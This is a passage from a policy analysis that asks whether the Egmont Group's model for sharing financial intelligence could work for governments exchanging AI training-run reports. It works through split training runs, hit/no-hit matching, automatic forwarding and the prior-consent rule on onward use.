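Compute regulators could start cheaply by following this example, since a network can work for years on equipment that one government maintains. But they might not accept that arrangement. FIUs let an American agency control access to their channel when most of them wanted the same thing from it, help against money laundering. A Chinese regulator would be unlikely to send reports about Chinese developers through a system run by the US Commerce Department, however good the encryption, and the US government would presumably be just as reluctant to use a system in Beijing.

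Egmont now spreads control more widely. The Heads of FIU set the strategy and approve major policies. A board oversees the system and is chaired by a Secure Web Representative. The board also includes the group's Executive Secretary and two to five other people from member units. All except the Executive Secretary serve renewable two-year terms. After the elections of July 2025, the board had members from the units of El Salvador, India, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, according to the Egmont Group's *2025 Egmont Plenary Luxembourg Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The secretariat in Canada handles daily operations and security.

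Members pay for the system through their annual dues, which are based 75% on a country's GDP and 25% on its GDP per head, with a minimum and a maximum. A small unit therefore pays less than a large one, but both have the same right to use the network. Observers, governmental or intergovernmental bodies outside the membership, may also receive limited access.

Security depends on the units as much as on the network. Under the Egmont Group's Principles, each unit should use encryption, check that staff have the necessary clearance, and restrict access to its offices and computers. It must protect foreign information at least as well as similar domestic information. The Chair can suspend a unit's access in an emergency if the unit poses a security threat. In February 2026 the Egmont Group announced on its *News and Events* page that it was looking for a firm to audit the secretariat's IT security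 independently. Such an audit may find weaknesses in the central system, but it does not cover how units protect the messages they have received.

The Principles also allow members to use other recognised networks that are at least as secure, reliable and effective as the Secure Web. They give FIU.net, which links the EU's units, as an example. A new exchange for training-run reports could likewise adopt a standard for channels before it had a channel of its own.

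### How much the members exchange

The Egmont Group's figures for 2024 show how rarely the members question each other compared with the number of reports they receive.

| In 2024 | Total | Per request |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from one member to another | 22,625 | 1 |
| Spontaneous disclosures to foreign FIUs and other foreign authorities | 106,736 | 4.7 |
| Suspicious transaction reports received | 22,601,956 | 999 |
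| Threshold reports received | 852,208,870 | about 37,700 |

The ratio of requests to suspicious transaction reports is only a rough guide, because requests vary so much in how many people or companies they cover. If every request had covered 50, they would have covered 1.13 million subjects in total, or one for every 20 reports. The true total must be well below that, but nobody outside the units can tell by how much.

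The totals also depend on which members fill in the annual survey, and 139 did so for the 2025 form. If a unit does not respond, both its reports and its requests are missing from the totals, so the ratio could be too high or too low. The ratio also does not measure the share of reports that lead to a request abroad, because some requests begin with the police or another agency rather than a bank's report.

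The 22,625 requests average about 124 for each of the 182 members, or between two and three a week. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* gives 22,538 exchanges in 2017, when the group had 164 members, or about 137 each. If the two totals are comparable, the volume has barely changed. "Exchanges" may not mean quite the same as "requests", so the lower average doesn't establish that each member now makes fewer requests, but there is no sign here that traffic rose in proportion to membership.

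There are nearly five times as many spontaneous disclosures as requests. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the count of disclosures includes messages to foreign authorities other than FIUs, while the count of requests covers only those between members. The EU may account for part of the disclosures, since its units also share reports that concern another member state. Even within the EU, practice differs between countries and causes delays, according to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority. International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges* describes the authority's proposed common rules.

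Egmont's members handle more than 120,000 requests and disclosures a year, largely by hand. An exchange among five or ten compute regulators might handle a few hundred, which ordinary encrypted email could manage. Its difficulties would be with the content and timeliness of the messages rather than their number.

### How fast and how good the answers are

Egmont does not appear to publish response times for its whole membership. The best public evidence comes from mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries and bodies assess one country's anti-money-laundering system. In December 2025, the Egmont Group issued a comparison of these evaluations for the 23 countries and territories in its Europe II region, which include Britain, Israel, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and some very small states. The FIUs of Azerbaijan and Gibraltar led the comparison.

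Evaluators rated international cooperation "high" in one of the 23 countries, "substantial" in 14, "moderate" in 8 and "low" in none. The ratings also cover courts and police, so an FIU may be better or worse at cooperating than its country's rating suggests.

The written findings are less favorable than the ratings. Foreign partners were generally satisfied with units in the "moderate" group, but these units often answered late because they were waiting for a bank or another domestic agency. Some had no clear way of deciding which requests to handle first. They also sent few spontaneous disclosures. Even in the "substantial" group, some replies took several months, long enough to compromise an investigation, and spontaneous disclosures were scarce. The worldwide total of these disclosures is nonetheless large, perhaps because a few very active units send most of them.

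Only San Marino received the top rating. It can answer requests within days, often shares information without being asked, and has signed many agreements with foreign units. It is also one of the smallest countries in the world, so its unit may be a better guide to what is possible with few requests waiting than to what Britain or Türkiye could achieve.

Of the 23 evaluations, 18 date from before the Heads of FIU approved the new Secure Web in July 2023, and the oldest is from 2015, so practice may have improved since. But most of the delays that evaluators describe occur after the message has arrived, while someone looks for a company's owner or waits for a bank to reply, and a better network does little to shorten them. A compute regulator could reply faster when the answer was already in a report on file. If it had to find out which customer had rented a group of chips, it would have to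 wait for the compute provider, much as an FIU waits for a bank.

The guidance lists four criteria for judging a reply: whether it came in time, how much of the question it covered, how detailed it was, and whether it added anything relevant. These criteria are sensible, but they depend on feedback from the unit that asked. The regional comparison found that the weaker performers lacked formal arrangements for giving that feedback.

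A jurisdiction can also have a good record of answering foreign requests but make little use of information at home. Evaluators rated Gibraltar and the Isle of Man "substantial" for international cooperation but "low" for their own use of financial intelligence. Across the region, the Egmont Group found that jurisdictions with higher ratings for that use often had police and prosecutors who systematically used what the FIU sent them. A compute regulator could have the same problem if it learned promptly of a foreign training run but no agency in its country had both the power and the will to act on it.

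On 23 October 2026 the Egmont Group's *News and Events* page carried an item headed "Reaching New Speed in FIU-to-FIU Information Sharing", about its Chair's part in that week's summit of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, an association of public bodies and private companies. The coalition's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which gives the summit's conclusions, is more sober. It reports that FIUs "receive reports they cannot match across borders" and that geopolitics is straining the trust on which sharing depends. Participants spoke on condition that nobody would be quoted by name, so readers cannot tell how many of them work in FIUs. The matching tool now in development is meant to address the first problem, but software is unlikely to do much to restore trust.

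## Would exchange on request reveal a training run split between countries?

Exchange on request would probably not reveal a split run unless one of the countries already suspected the developer. An Egmont-style request begins with a named subject and a reason to think that a particular foreign agency knows something about it. If a developer splits a run into parts too small to report, neither regulator has a name to ask about or a reason to ask. Lower thresholds would be of limited help, because each regulator would then hold a report without knowing that the other report exists.

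### A run in two countries

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40 percent of a peak of 10^15. Seventy days is about 6.05 million seconds, so the run comes to

50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 6.05 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer puts 30,000 chips in country A and 20,000 in country B, with a different compute provider in each. Each provider reports only its own share, and the developer reports nothing.

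| | Country A | Country B | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| FLOP per day | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| FLOP after 70 days | 7.3 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Passes 10^25 | day 10 | day 15 | day 6 |
| Passes 10^26 | never | never | day 58 |

If both countries set their reporting threshold at 10^26, neither provider has to file a report, even though the run as a whole passes the threshold on day 58. However willing the two regulators are to cooperate, neither has a record of the run that would prompt it to ask the other for information.

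If both countries lowered the threshold to 10^25, A's regulator would learn that somebody is training on 30,000 chips, and B's would learn that somebody is training on 20,000. Both reports would be accurate and look like ordinary business for a cloud company. To request information from B under the Egmont Group's Principles, A's analyst would have to describe the case and its possible link with B, but A's report doesn't mention B. The analyst could write to every member instead, but the Principles discourage that. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would be worse, because A would receive a report but B would not, since B's share of the run would fall just below the threshold.

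The developer can also respond to a lower threshold by splitting the run further. Thirteen equal parts of about 3,850 chips would each use roughly 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the 10^25 threshold. Governments could keep lowering the size at which monitoring starts, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

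Exchange on request could also be too slow. Egmont's 30 business days for a first reply come to 42 calendar days if there are no holidays. Even if A's analyst knew to write to B on the first day of the run, a reply that took the full 30 business days would arrive with 60 percent of the training done. More realistically, A's provider passes 10^25 on day 10 and takes two weeks to file, the time the EU gives developers. If A's regulator writes to B the day it receives the filing, the reply is due around day 66. If B's regulator starts the exchange instead, A's reply is due on day 71, the day after the run ends.

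### Can developers train across distant sites?

Large companies can already split a training run, at least between their own data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that Google trained Gemini 1 and 1.5 across several data centers. Public estimates put the hardware at 12 to 19 "superpods" of 4,096 chips each, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips. The lower figure is close to the example. Google has not said how many sites it used. Meta trained its Llama 2 and 3 models in one or two data centers.

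The industry has since invested in the practice. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers, according to the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, cited in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In a post about its NeMo 25.02 software, the chipmaker NVIDIA says training across several data centers is "becoming essential" because single sites run short of power, cooling and space. NVIDIA sells the equipment, so it has a reason to overstate the need, but the software exists and other companies can use it.

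Distance makes training harder because the chips must keep their copies of the model synchronized. In ordinary training, each chip computes a correction to the model's parameters from its share of the data, and the system averages the corrections before the next step, often within seconds. Suppose the run in A and B trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of corrections is 800 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take just over a minute, so chips that had to do this at every step would be idle most of the time.

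Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the resulting problems for regulators, describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, the one-minute transfer would take about 3 percent of the time. It is unclear whether a model forty times larger than INTELLECT-1 would learn as well while synchronising so rarely. Google's researchers are still working on such methods, most recently in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

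The evidence is weaker for runs that combine many scattered machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but it also cites a judgement that it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with the frontier. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the run in A and B. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI estimates that such training is growing about twentyfold a year. It considers frontier-scale runs over the internet technically feasible, but thinks developers of decentralized training are unlikely to gather enough computing power for one this decade.

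The run in A and B needs two big data centers with a good line between them rather than many scattered machines, and a well-funded company could probably arrange that today. The better objection is that few companies would have a commercial reason to do so. Fifty thousand chips of this kind draw about 70 megawatts, and Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, put a single site in Memphis at 350 megawatts before its planned expansion. The article also illustrates a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to enlarge individual sites first. Splits across borders should therefore be fairly rare at the size of the example, and a regulator who found one would have some reason to ask why the developer had split the run. At much larger sizes, developers may have to split runs anyway, so a regulator could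 infer very little from a split.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the argument of one critic, Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. That seems too strong for a run on 50,000 rented chips, since two companies know who is paying for them. It may be right if thousands of small clusters do the same work in the future.

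### The case for requests

Requests work much better once a regulator has a lead. Suppose a former employee tells A's regulator that the customer with 30,000 chips is also using machines in B. The regulator can name the company, explain the link and ask B how many chips the company rents there, of what type, and since when. If B replies that the company has rented 20,000 of the same chips since the same week, A's regulator can roughly estimate the total.

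A request to B can succeed even if B never received a report, as long as B's regulator has the power to question the compute provider. The lead could also come from a journalist, an electricity company or the intelligence services. Exchange on request can therefore uncover a split run whose parts all fall below the reporting thresholds, but only if someone already suspects it.

Requests also expose very little. B learns that A is interested in one company, and A learns about one contract, while every other report stays where it was. A shared database of the world's largest training runs would be an obvious target for spies and competitors, and some government would have to host it, whereas requests need no central body. The Egmont Group's chair said in a speech in Dublin in April that effective sharing in banking depends on timely, targeted intelligence that people can act on (Egmont Group,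 2026). The chair also cited a rapid response program for online fraud, in which early action makes victims much more likely to recover their money. Units can evidently work faster than the 30-day norm when they prepare for a particular kind of case.

A small group of regulators could also drop the rule against writing to every member. If ten compute regulators each wrote to the other nine once a month, listing every customer above 10^25 FLOP, they would send 90 messages a month, and A and B would find each other within weeks if the customer used one name. This is probably the easiest fix, but the regulators would then be pooling their reports by email and would lose most of the privacy that made exchange on request attractive.

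When countries exchange information only on request, an official must think of a question before any foreign information arrives. Pooling puts reports side by side, either in one database or through automatic copies and searches, so an official can notice something nobody had thought to ask about, such as a training run deliberately split between countries.

### How European units match and forward reports

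FIUs face the same difficulty when a launderer uses banks in several countries, and European FIUs have gone furthest in dealing with it. Their network, FIU.net, started in 2002. The European Commission has hosted it since 2021 and launched a rebuilt version on 3 February 2025, according to Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025). At launch, it linked the FIUs of the 27 EU countries and Norway with Europol, the EU's police agency. Iceland and Liechtenstein were due to join. The Commission is due to hand the network to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority by 10 July 2027.

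FIU.net has a function for working on a case, much like Egmont's exchange, and two functions that Egmont has lacked. Cross-border reporting lets a unit quickly send a bank's suspicious transaction report to the other countries it concerns. Hit/no-hit matching lets a unit check in real time whether another country's unit already knows of a particular person or company, without either unit showing its list.

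The matching technology is called ma³tch. FCInet, a network of tax and financial-crime investigators begun by agencies in the Netherlands and Britain, uses the same technology. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) studies FCInet and explains how the matching works. An agency chooses the records it is willing to compare, such as names and dates of birth, and puts them in a standard format. Software turns them into a filter, a scrambled file from which nobody can read the original names. The agency sends the filter to a partner, which checks its own records against it.

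If a record matches, the partner learns that the sender probably has it too. The match is uncertain because the software deliberately introduces some error, and differences in how agencies record the same person add more. The sender is not told about the match. The partner then has to send the sender an ordinary request to rule out a false match and find out what the sender knows.

So matching leads to requests, and mainly removes the need to guess which country to ask. Without it, as Geelhoed and Hoving point out, an investigator who doesn't know where a suspect has gone may have to write to many countries. Each has to process the request and learns that the person is under investigation, though most have no use for that information.

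Geelhoed and Hoving also conclude that a filter counts as personal data even though it is scrambled, and that sending one is a form of spontaneous disclosure. An agency therefore needs legal authority to send a filter, just as it does to send a letter. Data-protection law would matter less to compute regulators, who would mostly handle companies' names, but they would still need a legal basis for sending confidential business information in scrambled form.

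### Egmont's matching project

In 2024 the Egmont Group invited companies to build a matching system for its own, much larger membership, with proposals due by 6 November. Before sending a request, a unit could check whether another unit had a record of the same subject. The software would transform the data on each unit's own computers, and only transformed data could leave them. Any follow-up would go over the Egmont Secure Web. Units could form small groups for matching or choose not to take part.

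Some of the design principles show how hard this is with so many members. The system has to run on very different national computer systems, treat every unit equally and demand no excessive effort from any. The Egmont Group also ranks security above ease of use. Each unit pays for and protects its own connection, so a poor unit could be unable to take part despite having an equal right to do so.

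The timetable called for detailed plans by the end of March 2025 and a decision by the Heads of FIU that July, with work to start the same month if they agreed. The Egmont Group's annual report for 2024–2025 describes the system as still in development. By late January 2026 there were pilots, which the group's advisory committee reviewed along with progress on implementation at meetings in Tanzania (Egmont Group, *2026 Egmont WG/RG Meetings, Arusha, Tanzania*, 2026). *Poland’s Elzbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz is re-elected chair of Egmont Group of FIUs* (Boffa, 2026) lists six projects that the July 2026 plenary endorsed for the next strategic plan. Matching is not among them, probably just because work already under way needed no new endorsement. There is no public sign that the membership as a whole uses the system yet.

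The next strategic plan could also go further and require members to exchange information more systematically, according to *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* in Money Laundering Bulletin. That would be a marked change, because participation in matching is voluntary. Either way, after three decades of experience with requests, Egmont has concluded that requests alone are inefficient. Anyone who copies the 2025 procedure for AI would be copying a procedure that Egmont is already trying to improve.

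### What matching would find, and what it would miss

In the example of countries A and B, suppose the threshold is 10^25 and the same company rents in both. B's regulator sends A a filter made from the customer names in its reports. A checks its own list against the filter, finds one match, and now has a reason to write to B. Matching fixes the main weakness of requests in this case, but only because both regulators have a report and both reports use the same name.

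A developer trying to hide a training run would rent computing power through a different company in each country, so the names would differ and the filter would find no match. Regulators could also match other details, such as the ultimate owner, the directors or the bank account that pays the bills. Each extra field would make evasion harder, although a patient developer could vary all of them.

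Matching also cannot add two FLOP figures together. The technology tests whether two records are the same, and there is no reason for 7.3 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 to be the same. If two FLOP figures did match, it would most likely be a coincidence. A regulator can calculate the total only after a hit, by asking the other regulator for its figure and adding the two.

Ignoring the names and adding every combination of figures would not help either. If ten regulators each held five reports, there would be 1,125 possible pairs of reports from different countries, before counting runs split three ways. Many pairs would exceed 10^26 because they combined two large, unrelated runs. Cryptographic methods for adding secret numbers could spare B from revealing its figure to A, but the regulators would still face the harder problem of knowing which figures belonged to the same run.

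The small number of large developers reduces false hits but makes a regulator's list harder to keep secret. At an error rate of 1 percent, an FIU that checked a million names would get about ten thousand false hits, while a compute regulator that checked a hundred would get about one. But suppose B's filter contains 30 companies, and A can think of a hundred that might train a large model. A could add all hundred to its own records, run them against the filter and recover most of B's customer list, with perhaps one wrong name. This method is much less useful against a bank database of millions of people. Matching might therefore protect compute regulators' lists less than it protects those of FIUs, and regulators that adopted it would need a rule that members may test only companies on which they hold a genuine report.

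### What compute regulators would have to add

The most useful addition would be automatic forwarding, like FIU.net's cross-border reporting. Suppose the developer is based in a third country, C, and each compute regulator must send every report about a foreign customer to the customer's home country. A and B both forward their reports to C, where an official sees 7.3 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^25 under the same name and can add them. This works even though neither A nor B suspected anything and there is no central database.

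C might not want to tell anyone, particularly if the developer is a national favorite. Requiring C to report the total back to A and B would help, as would sending copies to more than one country. The Egmont Group's Principles already define "joint analysis" as two or more units examining intelligence together and sharing methods and tools. In January 2026, the Group's working group on information exchange approved a project to develop the practice. Compute regulators could do joint analysis with a weekly call and a spreadsheet, as long as someone was assigned to add up the figures.

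Forwarding works only if compute providers file reports, and the threshold for filing would have to be well below the size of run that worries governments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses required reporting by both cloud providers and developers. It also counts computing power as one "cluster" if it can be viewed as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. A law with that definition would make clear that the developer in A and B is conducting one run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and must report it, but it would not let either provider see the other's chips.

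The form would need a few more lines than the European notice. It should give the customer's ultimate owner, the number and type of chips, the dates, and any data center elsewhere that the machines regularly exchange data with. The last item would be the most useful, since it would give A's regulator a link to B even if the two customers had different names. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might expose a split run, but says this would be difficult unless providers share what they see.

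Traffic is an imperfect clue, however. With one exchange every 38 minutes, the 400-billion-parameter run would average less than 3 gigabits a second in each direction, which might not stand out at a large data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says that developers can also lengthen the interval between exchanges by several training steps to obscure the pattern.

The timing of the reports matters as much as their content. If providers filed when a customer booked the chips, A and B could forward their reports before training started, and C could have a total in the first week. Reports filed on completion would only document a run that had already finished. The regulators would also need a deadline of a few days for answering follow-up questions, which should be manageable when the provider already has the answer in a contract.

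Some split runs would go undetected even then. A developer might use unrelated front companies and disguise the traffic between them, or put part of the run in a country that collects no reports. *The Closing Window* considers several measures for runs spread over small clusters, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet service providers help spot suspicious transfers, and using intelligence agencies directly. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, from which officials could at least learn that a country had 20,000 chips nobody had accounted for. None of these measures has a counterpart in Egmont's procedure, and governments may be reluctant to share what their intelligence agencies find with a group that includes their rivals.

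## Would the prior-consent rule work for training-run reports?

The prior-consent rule would probably work well when a compute regulator wants to show a foreign report to a safety-testing institute, but badly when the regulator wants to show it to an export-control office or an intelligence service. Governments would send more reports if they could decide who else read them. But a training-run report can be valuable to the first official who reads it, and a rule about passing it on does little to stop that official from benefiting from it.

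### What the rule allows

Under the Egmont Group's charter, members exchange information freely so that other units can analyse it. A unit that receives information may not pass it on, or use it for any other purpose, without the prior consent of the unit that provided it.

The Egmont Group's Principle 38 lets a unit use foreign information only for the purpose for which it was requested or supplied. The unit needs permission to pass the information to another authority or any third party, or to use it itself for a new administrative, investigative, prosecutorial or judicial purpose. If the Belgian FIU asked Singapore about the café in order to trace laundered cash, it could not, without permission, give the answer to an office reviewing the café's alcohol licence.

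The glossary the Egmont Group adopted in January 2023 also separates leads from evidence, and a sender may consent to one use but not the other. If Singapore consented only to intelligence use, a prosecutor in Antwerp could learn from its answer which account to investigate, but could not show the answer to a court. To get evidence for court, the prosecutor would normally need to make a formal legal request, which takes longer.

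The Heads of FIU added Principles 29 and 41, among others, in July 2025. Under Principle 29, the sender should state in its reply who may see the information and what they may use it for. Principle 41 requires a unit whose files other agencies can search directly to store foreign information so that those agencies can reach it only as far as the sender's consent allows. Under Principle 39, which is older, foreign information gets at least the same confidentiality as similar information from domestic sources.

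Under Principle 32, a unit that answers a request should grant consent promptly and as widely as possible. It should refuse only if passing the information on

- would fall outside the scope of its rules on money laundering and terrorist financing,
- could impair a criminal investigation,
- would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person, a company or its own state, or
- would otherwise conflict with fundamental principles of its national law.

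A unit asked for consent should make any refusal explicit and explain it. Without an explicit refusal, the requesting unit may assume that it can pass the information to the authorities named in its request. The Heads of FIU adopted this wording in May 2022, after a project on obstacles to information exchange. The requesting unit still needs explicit consent to pass the information to anyone else.

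The Egmont Group's guidance suggests that a unit ask for consent when it requests information, especially in urgent cases, and say which institution will receive the information and why. If the law prevents the other unit from consenting, that unit should look for an alternative, such as putting the two countries' police forces in direct contact.

The presumption of consent doesn't cover spontaneous disclosures, because there is no request naming a recipient. The sender can grant consent in the same message, but if it doesn't, the recipient has to ask. Spontaneous disclosures far outnumber requests among Egmont's members, so most of their messages carry no presumed consent. This matters more for compute regulators, because the automatic forwarding that would best reveal a split training run consists entirely of unrequested reports.

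Some of Egmont's own documents don't yet reflect the 2022 wording. The sample request form in the guidance still has the requesting agency promise not to disclose information outside the agency without "prior written permission", and the sample cover letter for disclosures does the same. FATF, Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC's *International Co-operation on Money Laundering Detection, Investigation, and Prosecution Handbook* (2025) describes prior consent as "explicit approval". The Principles are binding and the forms are only samples, so the presumption ought to prevail, though a cautious analyst will probably still ask for consent.

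FATF's standard for countries is close to Principle 38 and in places matches it word for word. The Caribbean FATF, one of FATF's regional partners, publishes the text as CFATF's *Recommendation 40*. FATF (2012) lists an October 2023 revision to the recommendation's interpretive note, but the paragraph on onward use did not change. That paragraph applies to police forces and other authorities as well as FIUs, and the next one requires countries to have controls that limit information to its authorized uses. Neither paragraph contains a presumption of consent or a list of acceptable reasons for refusing it. A unit that never answered requests for consent could therefore comply with both paragraphs and still fall short of Egmont's Principles.

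### One report, five recipients

The run split between countries A and B is a test case. Suppose B's compute regulator hears from a former employee that a developer is using 30,000 chips in A as well as 20,000 in B. It writes to A's regulator and names B's safety-testing institute as the only other body that will see the answer. A's regulator replies with the compute provider's report, which gives the customer's owner, the type of chip, the dates and an expected total of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator also passes on what the developer has told it about the model's size and training data. Both regulators follow Egmont's Principles, with an AI safety law in place of the money-laundering law.

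The institute is the easy case because B named it, so B can send it the report unless A explicitly refuses. The institute can use the dates to plan its tests, and A has little reason to object. The limit on purpose still applies, so the institute couldn't use the figures to publish a ranking of developers by computing power. If the institute and the regulator belong to the same agency, the report stays inside it and only the limit on purpose matters.

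B's export-control office wants the report because some of the chips in A may have come from B under a licence that forbids this customer from using them. B didn't name the office in its first request, so B has to write to A again and explain. A could answer that export control lies outside its AI safety law, or that the consequences would be clearly disproportionate to its interests. A would have some grounds for this, since a provider in A could lose its supply of chips for having filed an honest report. B could have named the office in its first request, but then A might have refused or sent a much less detailed reply.

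In some countries the regulator and the export-control office could be the same body, as they would have been under the American proposal of September 2024. Such an agency would not have to pass a foreign report to another agency to use it for export control. Principle 38 would still forbid that use without consent, but an official who does both jobs would have to disregard what they had read in the report when working on export control.

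FIUs do work with intelligence services. According to the Egmont Group's guidance, units in an Egmont project on the terrorist group ISIL found exchange with those services crucial to their work against terrorism. But ISIL was a common enemy, while A's government may be proud of a leading AI developer and want to protect it. A would almost certainly refuse to let B's intelligence service see the report.

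B's intelligence service may not want the regulator to ask, either. A proper request for consent names the institution that wants the report and gives a reason, so A would learn that B's spies are interested in the developer. The service would learn more by reading the file secretly. If it can search the regulator's database, Principle 41 requires the regulator to keep the service from seeing A's report. Whether the regulator could still do that under a national-security order depends on B's law, not on the regulators' agreement.

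Next, a committee of B's parliament reads about the run in a newspaper and summons the head of the regulator. Under Principle 32, senders should be generous towards "competent authorities", but a parliament probably isn't one, so A would have no duty to consent or to explain a refusal. The regulator could instead tell the committee how many foreign reports it had received that year. But so few companies train the largest models that even the count might reveal something, particularly if there had been only one report.

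The third country is C, where the developer is based. The Egmont Group's guidance encourages units to bring in other countries with a clear link to a case, provided they have consent. B can ask A for permission, or ask A to write to C itself. B needs nobody's permission to send C its own figure of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It may not add that the whole run comes to 1.2 × 10^26, because C could then subtract:

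1.2 × 10^26 − 4.8 × 10^25 ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is A's figure, apart from rounding. The same problem arises if A and B both forward their reports to C and C sends back the total, since each can subtract its own share. C would therefore need consent from both before it reported a sum. A yes-or-no answer would reveal less. If C said that the run exceeded 10^26, B would learn only that A's part was at least 5.2 × 10^25.

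### Why a sender would want the rule

Without the rule, A would have to assume that anything it sent to B's regulator might reach B's export-control office, intelligence agencies and press, and it would decide what to send with the worst of those readers in mind. With the rule, A can send the report for analysis and decide later whether anyone else may see it.

FATF, the Egmont Group, INTERPOL and UNODC make this case for the rule in their handbook. The unit that supplied the information can weigh the risks of each new use, including the risk to its own investigations, before it agrees. The four organisations warn that breaches of confidentiality destroy trust and may make a country liable under international law. The handbook draws on questionnaire responses from 106 jurisdictions and a session with practitioners. It is good evidence of what officials believe about trust, but it doesn't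 measure how much less they would share without the rule. Egmont's members exchange a lot of information under the rule, so it at least doesn't prevent sharing.

Trade secrets strengthen the argument. The café's bank statements have no commercial value to the Belgian state, while a description of how a leading developer trains its models could be worth a great deal to a competitor in B. Items that look harmless separately can also reveal more in combination. Anyone who knows that the full run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and that the model has 400 billion parameters can use the usual rule of thumb to work out how many tokens the developer trained it on:

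1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13, or 50 trillion tokens

The developer may have wanted to keep the amount of training data secret. If A consented to the release of the FLOP total and a different government released the parameter count, a competitor could work out the amount of data from the two figures, even though neither government had disclosed it. A sender that controls onward use can at least keep track of what has already been released.

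Not everything in a report needs this protection. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training, and how much computing power it has used. Regulators might therefore let a FLOP total circulate fairly freely and require strict consent only for details of the model's design and training data. The total would have given B most of what it needed in the example.

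Companies may still object to the exchange. Heim and colleagues expect oversight through compute providers to raise worries about national competitiveness, and say it could affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. A customer in A that learns its provider's reports may reach B could move to a provider in a country outside the exchange. A promise that B's regulator will show the reports to nobody without A's consent only partly answers this concern, because the customer has to believe the promise and may have no reason to trust A's regulator to refuse consent.

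The national-security objection is harder to meet. If a report gives a data center's address and the date training ends, a foreign intelligence service can learn from it where and when to try to steal the finished model. Some governments will refuse to send such details to a rival under any rule about onward use, because they expect the rival to break it. The consent rule probably can't overcome that distrust, though it can encourage cautious partners to share more.

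### What a veto costs

The sender's control over its information also lets it limit what the recipient can do. Suppose the institute in B concludes that the model would be dangerous, and B's regulator wants to warn the public. The warning would disclose A's information, so A has to agree. A may refuse if the developer is an important employer there or if A's armed forces plan to use the model. The public isn't a competent authority, so Principle 32 wouldn't oblige A to be generous with its consent or to explain a refusal.

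The Egmont Group's Principles have no emergency exception to the prior-consent rule. Since July 2025 they have told units to set up an emergency response framework for urgent threats, but they don't say that this framework overrides the need for consent. This may be workable for FIUs, because an emergency for them usually means money is about to leave an account, and the unit in the country that holds the money can often stop it. But a dangerous model could affect B even if every chip involved was in A.

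Delay might do as much harm as refusal. The Principles call for consent to be given "promptly" but set no number of days. The run in the example lasts 70 days, so a month of correspondence about consent would take up nearly half of it. The Principles also don't say whether B could treat silence as consent if it wrote again just to ask about a new recipient, so B would be wise to assume it could not.

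The prior-consent rule would also make it harder to share findings that draw on reports from several countries, because each country must consent before anybody can pass them on. If every country agrees nine times out of ten, and each decides independently, five countries will all agree 59 percent of the time and ten countries 35 percent. In practice countries would tend to follow their allies, so their decisions wouldn't be independent, but joint action would still be harder the more members contributed to it.

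B can avoid the veto if it can get the same information itself, because the rule covers only what A sent. If the developer sells its models in B, B's regulator might be able to demand the figures directly, as the AI Office can in the EU, and then use them as its own law permits. The veto therefore matters most when the developer has no business in B, which is also when B most needs A's help.

A would see this workaround differently, because B's regulator knows what to demand only from having read A's report. The design of most FIUs gives some protection against this problem. An administrative unit analyses reports and leaves prosecution to others, so consent clearly becomes necessary when information leaves the unit. The AI Office both analyses information and imposes penalties. If one of its analysts read a foreign report and a colleague opened an inquiry a few days later, outsiders would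 struggle to tell whether the report had prompted it.

A sender will seldom find out about misuse of that kind. Egmont's confidentiality cases against Colombia and the Vatican followed conspicuous events, a president's speech and a police raid. An official who privately tells a national AI company how much data its foreign competitor uses leaves no such trace. Suppose B gains 1 from the tip and would lose 10 if caught. B then benefits from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below one in ten, as it surely is for a private conversation.

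A could make leaked documents easier to trace by changing a digit in each copy, too slightly to affect any decision. It might send 7.31 × 10^25 to B and 7.32 × 10^25 to C, then look for either figure in the press. But this would only catch somebody who copied the number, and partners who discovered the trick might wonder what else A had altered.

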